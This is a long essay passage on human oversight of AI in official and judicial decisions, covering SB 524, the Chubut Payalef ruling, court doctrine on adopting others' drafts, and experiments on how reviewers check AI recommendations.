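Chiodo and colleagues describe human involvement mathematically, using the oracle machine from computability theory, which is an algorithm that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The algorithm *T* is the AI system with its workflow, and the oracle *f* is the human. The decision is the output *T* produces using *f*'s answers. They do not assume that the human answers correctly or consistently.

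The paper calls a question to the human a "real query" only if the possible answers send the computation down different branches, and those branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The power to stop the machine doesn't count. The paper distinguishes three classes by the number of real queries and illustrates them with a route planner.

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The planner offers one route, and the driver can take it or leave it. The machine computes a total function, meaning that its result is fixed for every input whatever the human thinks.
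- In an endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In mathematical terms this is a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction there is more than one real query, and the number need not be fixed in advance. The planner asks when the driver is leaving and what they need to bring, uses each answer to choose its next question, and may end up recommending the train. This is a Turing reduction.

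The paper mentions sign-off requirements when it describes trivial monitoring, but it does not discuss stepwise adoption. The rest of this mapping extends the paper's definitions.

Final sign-off can belong to either of the first two classes. If the caseworker can only approve or reject the finished notice, sign-off is trivial monitoring. If the caseworker can also rewrite the notice, it is an endpoint action, at least formally. Chiodo and colleagues warn that an endpoint action can become trivial monitoring when the human simply passes on the machine's result. They cite the SCHUFA case as an example and treat the lender as the human who simply accepted the credit scores, although the court treated SCHUFA's own calculation as the automated decision.

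The paper shows that a fixed list of questions, asked one after another, is computationally equivalent to one big question at the end. Stepwise adoption is therefore less interactive than it looks, even though the official answers several real questions. In Berg's case, three yes-or-no questions decide the outcome once the payroll figures are settled.

| Do the refunds count as income? | Was the phone call a valid report? | Debt before any waiver |
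|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | €1,200 |
| Yes | Yes | €400 |
| No | No | €600 |
| No | Yes | €200 |

The choice of whether to grant a waiver brings the number of possible notices to eight. The system could prepare all eight and let Keller pick one, with the same result as if he had answered the three questions in turn. Stepwise adoption with a fixed list is therefore only slightly more powerful than a single choice at the end, and weaker than a full involved interaction.

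The case for separate steps must rest on what people can handle. Chiodo and colleagues note that a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions far more easily than choose from 2²⁰ (over a million) options. Even with only eight notices to choose from, Keller would have to work out which legal question separates the €600 notice from the €200 one. With separate steps, he is asked that question directly and his answer is recorded.

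Stepwise adoption comes closer to an involved interaction if the official can also ask questions. Keller might request a payslip, learn about the bonus, and then need to know whether Berg mentioned it on the phone. Nobody can fix the number of such questions in advance, so adding an "I need more information" button changes the nature of the procedure more than adding a seventh or eighth fixed step would.

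The definition of a real query also suggests a test for sham involvement. A tester can run Berg's file twice, changing only the official's classification, and compare the notices. If the debt changes from €400 to €200, the official's answer affects the result. If the notices are the same, the system may not be using the answer, and the tester should try more files.

A question can pass this test and still be pointless. If Keller could overwrite the result of the arithmetic, the request to confirm it would count as a real query, even though the machine can do the sum without help. The paper gives the example of asking a human "What is 1+1?" and expresses doubt that such questions would satisfy a legal requirement for meaningful involvement.

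Chiodo and colleagues recommend that the human do more than make a final decision, but they consider a trade-off unavoidable. Frequent questions make the process easier to explain, because each one shows what the machine is doing at that point. They also make responsibility harder to assign, because the human's answers influence what the machine asks next and its questions influence how the human sees the case. The human's contribution is easier to identify when they make a single decision at the end.

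This objection seems weaker for a fixed list of steps than for a free conversation with a chatbot. Someone can use Keller's record to recalculate the debt with any one of his answers changed, and to see that his classification reduced it by €200. But the record can't show how the system influenced Keller. For example, a draft that dwelt on Berg's failure to report might have made Keller less willing to accept the phone call.

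### California's rule for AI-drafted police reports

A California law already specifies adoption in some detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*), and police agencies had to adopt the required policy by 1 January 2026 (LCW, *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*). The law covers systems that draft police reports from body-camera or dashboard recordings, or from an officer's dictation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that supporters expect such tools to save time.

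The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has four main requirements.

- The officer who prepared the report must sign it, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the final report.
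- The agency must keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio behind the report.

Under another provision, only the signed report, not a draft, can count as an officer's statement. This prevents a draft from taking legal effect by default and draws the kind of line between draft and statement that Fuller's channelling function requires.

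The law falls short of the seven-part procedure. The officer signs once for the whole report, so this is final sign-off, and doesn't have to give reasons for keeping or changing anything. A defence lawyer who obtains both the first draft and the signed report can see what changed, but may not be able to tell who changed it or why. If the two are identical, comparing them doesn't show how much the officer checked. The section requires agencies to keep the draft but does not itself give defendants a right to see it.

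LCW, a law firm, lists a record of edits among the law's requirements, but the enacted text doesn't require one. The firm may have relied on an earlier version, since a California Legislature floor analysis (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the audit trail. Another analysis by the Legislature reports that the bill's author said it aimed to provide transparency without impairing police use of AI, which may help explain why it requires little of the officer beyond a signature.

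The law is only a partial model for administrative decisions. A police report is evidence, and the officer was usually at the scene and can compare the draft with their memory. Keller never met Berg and has only the file. He also has to draw legal conclusions, and he can't verify that a classification is "true and correct" the way an officer can verify the colour of a car. His signature would need different wording, such as "I considered these documents and decided these six questions."

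### Should the official decide before seeing the output?

In the procedure so far, Keller sees the system's proposal before he decides. He could instead record his own answer first. The EDPS warns that a system's outputs can frame the available choices and nudge the user towards a conclusion. An official who writes "the refunds are not income" before seeing the proposal has formed a view without that influence.

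Suppose an official classifies each file before seeing the system's output. The official and the system each misclassify 10 of every 100 files, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two possible answers. Both will be wrong on one file. They will disagree on 18, nine where only the system is wrong and nine where only the official is, and each disagreement prompts a second look. If the official instead sees the output first and always follows it, all 10 of the system's errors go through without a second look. The benefit of deciding first would be smaller in practice, because a badly labelled payroll file can mislead both, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

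Deciding first also has drawbacks. It takes longer, and the official has to form a view without the system's help. Some officials may defend their first answer instead of reconsidering it. A compromise is to let the system collect and display the evidence, but hide its proposed classification until the official has recorded an answer. Keller would see the payroll lines and the phone note from the start. He would also see the arithmetic, because he doesn't need to form an independent opinion on a sum.

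### Should the parties know?

California requires disclosure on the police report itself, while Brazil lets judges decide whether to mention AI and relies on an internal log. The main argument for disclosure is that it lets the people affected look for the mistakes these systems tend to make. Kate Chatfield, who directs the public defenders' association, argued in a press release from the California Senate that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors.

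Disclosure can also damage a text's standing. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe a condolence email that a college at Vanderbilt University sent to students after a shooting at another university. Students were upset when a note in the email disclosed that ChatGPT had helped write it. Avery's experiment with court rulings, described earlier, found a similar loss of moral authority. But secrecy may only postpone the reaction. Bob Dylan's publisher had to refund buyers of "hand-signed" books after fans compared photographs online and found identical autopen signatures.

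If every letter from the agency carries a general label stating that AI wrote it fully or in part, Berg learns nothing about her own case and will probably stop noticing the label. A more useful notice would tell her that the system proposed counting the travel refunds as income and that the official excluded them. This detail matters even more when the official accepts a proposal, because the claimant then knows which finding came from the system and can check it.

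The agency might worry that claimants will quote rejected proposals against it. Under a rule like California's, a draft is not the official's statement, so a rejected proposal would never have been the agency's position. A claimant could still use it to argue that the question was open.

### Reasons for every step, or only for departures?

Many agencies would find it natural to ask for reasons only when an official departs from the output. This produces the least paperwork, and the explanations could help developers find faults in the system. But it can make disagreement more work than agreement, as with the Avola tool, and it leaves gaps in the record. Keller accepted the finding that Berg's breach ended with the phone call, so under this rule he would have written nothing about it, even though it cut the debt from €600 to €200. An auditor who doubted the finding would have no explanation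 to examine, and neither would a claimant whose official had accepted a harmful finding.

Requiring officials to give reasons for every step removes the imbalance but encourages them to write empty phrases. An official has little to write about a correct sum, and one who has to type "calculation checked" all day may start to fill in the important boxes with just as little thought.

A better rule makes the duty to explain depend on whether a step involves judgment. Keller would explain the classification, the breach and the waiver whether or not he agreed with the system, and would explain the payroll figures or the arithmetic only if he changed them. He would write three short explanations for Berg's file and would have no reason to accept a proposal just to avoid writing one. Someone still has to decide in advance which steps involve judgment, and an understaffed agency will be tempted to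 keep that list short.

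## What happens when an official signed but did not decide?

If an official signs a decision without really making it, the decision usually stands unless the person affected can find an error in it. Courts review the reasons an official gives but rarely investigate how the official arrived at them. Two courts in the Argentine province of Chubut disagreed about whether courts should investigate this, after a judge left a chatbot's words in a criminal judgment. An appeal court annulled the judgment in 2025, but the province's high court reversed the annulment five months later.

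### The leftover line

On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in the town of Esquel and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. A judge sitting alone convicted Raúl Amelio Payalef of the robbery on 4 June 2025 and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The ruling on his appeal, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), sets out the evidence. A police officer had recognised Payalef in footage from nearby security cameras, and an expert had compared the images with photographs of him, his clothes and his car. Three defence witnesses supported his claim that he was working elsewhere that day.

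Payalef's lawyer challenged both main pieces of evidence. The defence had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the footage, and the expert's report was dated later than the date announced for the examination. The trial judge rejected both objections in section IV of the judgment. A line directly above that section translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

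The lawyer appealed on the evidence and the sentence, not on the use of AI. The three appeal judges noticed the line themselves while checking how the trial judge had answered the objections.

### Why the appeal court ordered a new trial

Chubut already had rules for this situation. In Acuerdo Plenario 5435/2025, its high court allowed judges and court staff to use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but prohibited them from delegating decisions to it. The rules also require trained professionals to check every output before it enters a case, and users to protect personal data, for instance by removing names.

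On 15 October 2025 the appeal court unanimously annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Each of its three members wrote a separate opinion.

Carina Estefanía thought the judge had probably delegated the decision. He had signed a judgment with the chatbot's line still in it, so at least he had not supervised the output properly. He had also not disclosed which tool he used or what he asked it to do, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. The directives the court quotes do not expressly require judges to disclose AI use in a judgment, but Estefanía derived that duty from the principles of transparency and supervision.

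Martín Zacchino did not think the line alone was enough to annul the judgment, since the rules permit AI assistance. In his reading, "re-edited" could mean harmless help with style. "Without citations" was more serious, because readers can't check whether the removed sources exist and support the argument. "Copy and paste" made it impossible to tell how much of the text came from the judge. He concluded that the judgment might have had reasons, but nobody could verify where they came from or whether they were valid.

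Hernán Dal Verme suggested that the judge might have wanted better wording, hidden his sources to make the text look like his own, or handed over the decision entirely. He also asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier conviction, which could have biased its answer. He checked the record of the oral verdict for an explanation from the judge, but found only a statement that both pieces of evidence were valid. In his view, reasons of unknown origin were no better than unsupported assertions, which don't count as reasons under the province's code of criminal procedure.

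The court did not decide the objections itself. If it had answered them for the first time on appeal, Payalef would have lost his right to have a second court review the reasons for his conviction. It also sent the file to the high court, which supervises judges, so that the high court could investigate the trial judge's conduct.

### Why the high court reversed the annulment

The prosecutors challenged the ruling and won on 13 March 2026. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut based its decision on the distinction between a judge's deliberation and the reasons the judge publishes. Deliberation is secret. It may include reading scholarship, talking to colleagues and using technical tools, none of which the judge has to document. Courts check whether the published reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent.

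Under the code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The appeal court had relied on its inability to reconstruct how the judge wrote section IV. The high court found that this did not prove that a machine had replaced the judge's deliberation or that the defence had suffered any harm.

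The AI rules did not change this result. The high court confirmed that they bind judges, but held that they do not add grounds for annulment to the code's closed list. A judge who breaks them may face professional consequences even though the judgment stands.

Payalef's conviction was still open to challenge. The high court sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the objections his lawyer had actually raised. That panel had to follow the high court's view on AI and annulment.

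One of those objections might succeed on the text alone. Section IV described the footage as "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that nobody had played it at the trial. The high court did not discuss this apparent error. A court can find such an error by comparing the judgment with the trial record, whether a chatbot or the judge introduced it.

### Who bears the risk of not knowing?

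Both courts agreed that judges must decide for themselves, and the high court held that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment. The courts disagreed about what to do when nobody can tell whether the judge exercised that control. The appeal court resolved the doubt in the defendant's favor, while the high court resolved it in favor of upholding the judgment.

A defendant will find it very hard to remove that doubt. To have a judgment annulled for lack of real review, he would have to prove that the judge did not review the output and that this harmed him. The evidence would be the prompts, the chatbot's answers and the judge's edits. But the judge need not keep any of these, and the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut considers it unacceptable for anyone to inspect a judge's deliberation. The defendant can therefore do little to enforce the judge's duty of real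 review.

The high court's position has practical advantages. Estefanía conceded that without the leftover line the appeal court would never have discovered the use of AI. Annulling such judgments would catch a judge who forgot to delete a sentence but miss one who delegated everything and cleaned up the text. Voiding every judgment of unverifiable origin could also put many rulings at risk. The administrative courts in the neighbouring province of Río Negro used AI assistance for 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). A losing party could challenge any of these for which the court had kept no record.

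The comparison between a chatbot and scholarship or colleagues is weaker, because a judge who reads a textbook still has to apply it to the defendant's objections, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished answer. Now that AI can write published reasons, a court that looks only at the text also has weaker evidence that whoever signed them thought about the decision.

Anna Berg's benefits case shows that signing without deciding matters most when the agency has discretion. If an official signs the €1,200 demand unread, and the letter says that all payments from an employer are income, Berg can ask a court to decide for itself whether they are. The court may exclude her travel refunds, in which case she has lost time but no money because the official did not consider them. The agency has discretion over the waiver, however, and a court will usually respect a reasonable choice. Suppose the letter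 states, "We have considered your rent arrears, but you can afford €20 a month." If the system wrote that sentence and nobody considered the arrears, the court would be deferring to a judgment that no official had made. Better drafting makes this problem worse, because a fluent system includes every fact that a court would expect to see.

### Must the person who decides hear the case?

American courts faced the same difficulty in the 1930s. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum prices for livestock dealers' services at the Kansas City stockyards, after a legally required hearing. The dealers complained that he had decided without hearing or reading the evidence and without considering their arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the dealers should have a chance to prove this. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must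 hear".

The court required the Secretary to consider the evidence behind his findings, but not to sit through the hearing. An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it. An AI summary of a file could count as similar help, as long as the official then weighs the evidence.

When the case returned in 1938, the court set the order aside because the dealers had never had a fair chance to answer the government's proposals. The Secretary had testified that he "dipped into" the bulky record to get its drift and had read the dealers' written arguments, but the court didn't decide whether that was enough.

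The dispute reached the Supreme Court again in 1941, after the dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The court held that the questioning should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the court thought administrators deserved the same respect. The 1936 duty remained, but the ruling took away the most direct way of proving a breach.

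The protection has limits. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a motorway through a park in Memphis, the court allowed officials to be questioned if they had made no formal findings. If they had made findings, questioning required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A line of chatbot text left in the decision might help to show bad faith, although carelessness alone is not enough. An official who signs polished reasons written by a machine is therefore better protected from having to testify than one who gives no reasons.

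### Adopting another person's findings or draft

*United States v. Raddatz* (1980) more closely resembles the adoption of an AI recommendation. The defendant, charged with a firearms offence, asked the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents, claiming that the agents had promised to have the charge dropped if he cooperated. A magistrate, a judicial officer who assists the trial judge, heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended that the judge admit the statements. The judge agreed without hearing any of the witnesses.

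The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. The statute required the judge to make a fresh determination but did not require a fresh hearing, and the judge could give the magistrate's proposal as much weight as sound discretion allowed. The dissenters doubted that anyone could decide from a written record who was telling the truth.

The majority added that rejecting a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing that witness could raise serious questions. It was therefore easier for a judge to agree with the magistrate than to disagree, as with the Avola tool. The majority had reason to trust the magistrate, who had seen the witnesses and worked under the court's control. A language model given a transcript has no more information about the witnesses than the judge has, so *Raddatz* gives limited support for trusting software in the same way.

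*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) began when Phyllis Anderson applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme and the city hired a man instead. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that she had suffered sex discrimination, then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. An appeal court distrusted those findings and reviewed the facts closely. The Supreme Court also criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings are the court's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

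The judge in that case had decided the main points before the lawyer drafted the findings, let the city respond to the draft, and issued a version that differed considerably from it. These precautions would suit AI drafts too, but a litigant who never sees the AI draft cannot respond to it as the city did. The rule on copied findings also protects careless adoption as much as careful work. If it applied to Payalef's judgment, section IV would belong to the judge no matter who wrote it, which is essentially what the Chubut high court decided.

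### Acting under dictation

In Britain, Australia, Canada and other common law countries, an official given a discretion by statute must exercise it personally. If the official just carries out someone else's wishes, courts call this acting under dictation and can quash the decision, even if the result would otherwise have been lawful. Officials may still take advice and follow a policy, as long as they remain willing to depart from it.

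The English case *Lavender v. Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) concerned a company that wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to allow this, but his policy was to refuse if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, and the housing minister refused. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision.

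An agency instruction to refuse a hardship waiver whenever the system recommends refusal looks similar to dictation. A court might hesitate to call the system's output dictation, because software has no wishes, but the objection to the official's conduct would be the same. Whoever wrote the instruction removed the choice that the statute gave the official.

The company in *Lavender* could prove its case because the refusal letter stated the policy. A benefits letter is unlikely to state that the official always follows the system. Berg would need the internal instruction or testimony from staff, and if officials click "Accept" out of habit, there is no instruction to find. The doctrine therefore works best against an agency that has written down that its officials defer to the system.

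### When a letter is not a decision

So far the absence of a real decision has been an argument for the person affected, but in the Australian case *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) it helped the government. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official entered information into a computer system, which produced a standard letter that the official did not read before it went out. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including the interest. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

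Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had never concluded that the office should cancel the interest, so the letter contained no decision to do so. In Austin's terms, the majority treated the unread letter as a misfire rather than a defective act that still succeeds.

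Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change now that computers increasingly make decisions without human thought. People arrange their affairs around official letters, and he objected to an authority disowning what it had formally told someone on the grounds that an official had meant something else.

The majority's test could hurt the people whom a requirement of human thought should protect. If Berg's agency sent her an unread letter waiving her debt, it might later deny that it had waived anything. If it sent her an unread demand, she could use the same test to argue that no one had decided she owed money, but she would need to know that the official hadn't read the letter. The tax office in Pintarich had a reason to let its official explain what he had done, because it wanted to escape the letter. An agency that wants to keep its demand has no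 such reason to volunteer the evidence. A deeming rule would settle in advance whether an unread letter counts as a decision.

### What the affected person can still do

An appeal on the reasons is the most reliable remedy, because the evidence is in the text. One example is a challenge to a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public education. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Judge Henry Wingate's first order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties. It also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record. Even the corrected version cited a case that does not exist. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeal court set aside a later order blocking the law and gave the case to another judge.

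Wingate explained in a letter, written after a senator asked about AI, that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft and the court had filed it by mistake before the usual review. This explanation did not come from the appeal. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not influenced the decision. That question counts uncertainty against the order, as the Esquel court did, but here the errors were plain to see. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes a similar case in Georgia, where an appeal court overturned a divorce decree that relied on invented cases. Appeals of this kind will become less useful as AI systems stop inventing things, even if officials review the output no better.

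Annulment for lack of a real decision is harder to obtain. It is most plausible where a statute requires an official to consider the case personally, or where documents show that the decision was dictated to the official. The AI rules in Chubut failed to support annulment partly because they could not add to the grounds listed in the code of criminal procedure. Legislators could amend the code to make a judge's failure to keep a record a ground for annulment. Disclosure of AI use would help people decide whether to investigate. Judges in the province of La Pampa must now identify documents prepared with AI assistance, as El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026) reports. This label gives less information than an adoption record would.

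An official can be disciplined for how they worked as well as for the result. A supervisory body may be able to obtain prompts and drafts that a litigant cannot, and it can punish carelessness without undoing a judgment. Chubut's code treats a judge's delegation of judicial functions to subordinate staff as misconduct, but this may not cover delegation to a chatbot. Discipline also doesn't release a prisoner or cancel a debt, and the person affected usually cannot compel it. Robinson notes that the appeal court in the Mississippi case imposed no sanction on Wingate.

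In the United States, it is almost impossible to win damages from a judge personally. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a claim that a state family judge had relied wholly on AI. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade had denied five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions together because they lacked a heading that local rules require. Phillips said the motions did include the heading, but not in capital letters, and inferred that software had missed it and nobody had checked.

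This is weak evidence, since a person can also overlook a heading. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, observes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of them.

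The federal court did not need to establish whether Parlade used AI. Judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority, unless the act is not judicial or they clearly lack all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which the court considered four factors, none of which concerns how the judge reached the ruling: whether the act was a normal judicial function, took place in chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and arose from dealings with her in her official role. On the first factor, the court wrote, "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function".

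The Australian majority in *Pintarich* required a mental process for a decision, whereas the Nevada court classified the act by its outward features. The two results are compatible because immunity has a different purpose, which is to let judges decide without fear of being sued. It would offer little protection if a litigant could defeat it just by alleging that the judge hadn't thought. As Reason points out, Phillips could still raise his objection on appeal in the state courts, through a petition asking a higher court to correct the judge, or in disciplinary proceedings.

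Not every official who signs has immunity this strong. Most American administrators have a weaker form, although those who act as judges within an agency can have absolute immunity. In Canada, the premier of Quebec had to pay a restaurant owner more than C$33,000 for having the owner's liquor licence cancelled (*Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, 1959). The owner successfully sued the person who gave the order, but when an AI system makes the decision, there is no equivalent person to sue. In the European Union, Berg could seek compensation from the agency under the GDPR if it had unlawfully automated her notice, but she would have to prove that the breach harmed her.

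## Do officials really check what they adopt?

Officials check much of what they adopt, but they also approve mistakes that a careful reader would notice, whether or not AI is involved. Courts seldom learn how an official reached a decision, so the best evidence comes from experiments and electronic records of how long people looked at something before approving it.

These studies measure three different things. Agreement is how often people follow an output. Error detection is how often they reject an output that is wrong. Decision quality is whether the final decisions are better than the ones people would have made without the system. Jonas Keller, the team leader in Anna Berg's benefits case, accepted four of the system's six proposals, an agreement rate of 67%. That rate doesn't measure whether the four proposals were right or whether he would have decided better alone.

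### Law students reviewing debt claims

An experiment connected with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County comes close to testing stepwise adoption. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a company that buys old debts asks for judgment because the defendant has not responded. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so usually nobody but the court checks the claim. Court staff have an average of four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

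The researchers built a tool that takes the requirements one by one. For each, a language model searches the file, recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and shows the passages it relied on. The reviewer then records an answer. Unlike the strictest version of stepwise adoption, the tool shows its recommendation before the reviewer has formed a view.

The participants were 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly chose which students could use the tool. The others had the same files and checklist but no recommendations. Three trained assistants had reviewed each case independently, and the researchers treated their majority view as the correct answer.

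On the average requirement, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 13 seconds (26%) faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool got right. They were slightly more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven main requirements, which suggests that they were not simply copying it, although these differences were not statistically significant.

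Reviewers can be accurate overall and still miss many errors. One requirement was that the creditor prove the chain of title, meaning every sale of the debt from one company to the next. Each group made 204 reviews, six of which involved defective proof, and both groups caught only half of these defects. A reviewer who marked every case "Satisfied" would have caught none, but would have been right in 198 of 204 reviews, or 97%. The students were less accurate, at 88% without the tool and 93% with it, because both groups also rejected many valid cases.

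The tool helped most when reviewers had to search many pages for a specific fact. For example, errors about the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. The improvement on chain of title, which takes more reasoning, was not statistically significant. In Berg's case, such a tool would probably be better at finding the note of her phone call than at helping Keller decide whether travel refunds count as income.

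Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted without the tool. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% needed corrected papers before judgment. They drew part of the sample from requests for judgment, whether or not the court had granted them. The court had granted all of these, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

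So people who work without an AI tool are not always careful. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the court's own staff used the tool. They know the work better than students do, but have less than half as much time. Under that pressure, the tool might help them more, or they might copy more of its mistakes.

### A trial with judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments, and six lectures on how to use it. Another 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

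Training greatly affected how much judges used the chatbot. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while judges given the chatbot and the general course sent only about 25 more.

Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had the chatbot and the targeted course, the estimate implies 1,848 additional resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. Judges did not report working longer hours, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the increase.

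The estimate is less certain than one might expect from the number of judges, because the court statistics cover whole districts and include only one year after the first course. Judges volunteered for the trial, so the share of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had signed up there. The comparison group also didn't stay untreated for the whole year. According to the trial's registration document, also called *Courts of Tomorrow*, 492 judges were to wait until November 2024 for access, but their course began that September.

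The trial did not measure how often judges agreed with JudgeGPT or caught its errors. If JudgeGPT misread a precedent and a judge copied the mistake, it could show up in the data only indirectly, through an appeal or a lower rating of the written opinion. The data include only appeals heard within the trial courts, since reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. A language model rated the opinions by comparing each judge's writing before and after the intervention, and the ratings, if anything, improved. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The ratings therefore have some value as a measure of writing and legal reasoning, but they can't show whether the judge checked the evidence.

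The chat logs partly show what judges delegated. Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the outcome and wanted help carrying it out. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to do more substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. The published results don't show whether judges examined the answers to those prompts closely or pasted them into rulings.

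*Judge AI* compares GPT-4o, which decided a simulated appeal alone, with 31 US federal judges. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well judges check a model's work.

### Earlier experiments with scores and predictions

Before language models, much of this research concerned numerical predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk scores in criminal cases, including the first randomised field trial, by Imai and colleagues. That trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rate did not differ significantly from that in the control group.

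The 70% figure overstates the assessment's influence, because judges would have made some of the same decisions without it. A separate analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' decisions and included cash bail too often. If so, the judges made better decisions than they would have by following every recommendation, though an agency that counted only agreement might have seen their departures from the system as a failure.

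Overriding an algorithm's recommendation doesn't always improve a decision. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some improved on the algorithm by overriding it, while others did worse. The successful judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones were more likely to jail defendants who lived in another state, although living out of state predicted little about later misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from sentencing recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

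Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges have not relied too heavily on risk-assessment tools, and that the effect on their decisions has been modest at most. In Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time, which counts against the fear that judges inevitably become more obedient to software. But a language model, unlike a risk score, can also write the judge's reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which writing with a chatbot shifted both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions towards the model's.

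Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment on what people do when they can correct a recommendation. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how other people had performed on a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from an algorithm or from people. The two sources were equally accurate and gave almost identical estimates.

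When students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points, so human oversight made the system more acceptable. It also made the students more confident, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. A human check should be most useful when an estimate has a large error, yet the students were less likely to adjust those estimates than ones with small errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

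The students had no expertise in the task and only a short profile to work from, so they had little basis for spotting a bad estimate. Keller has the payroll lines and the phone note, and can find a mistake by reading them. The experiment is a warning about reviewers who can change an output but have no good evidence to check it against.

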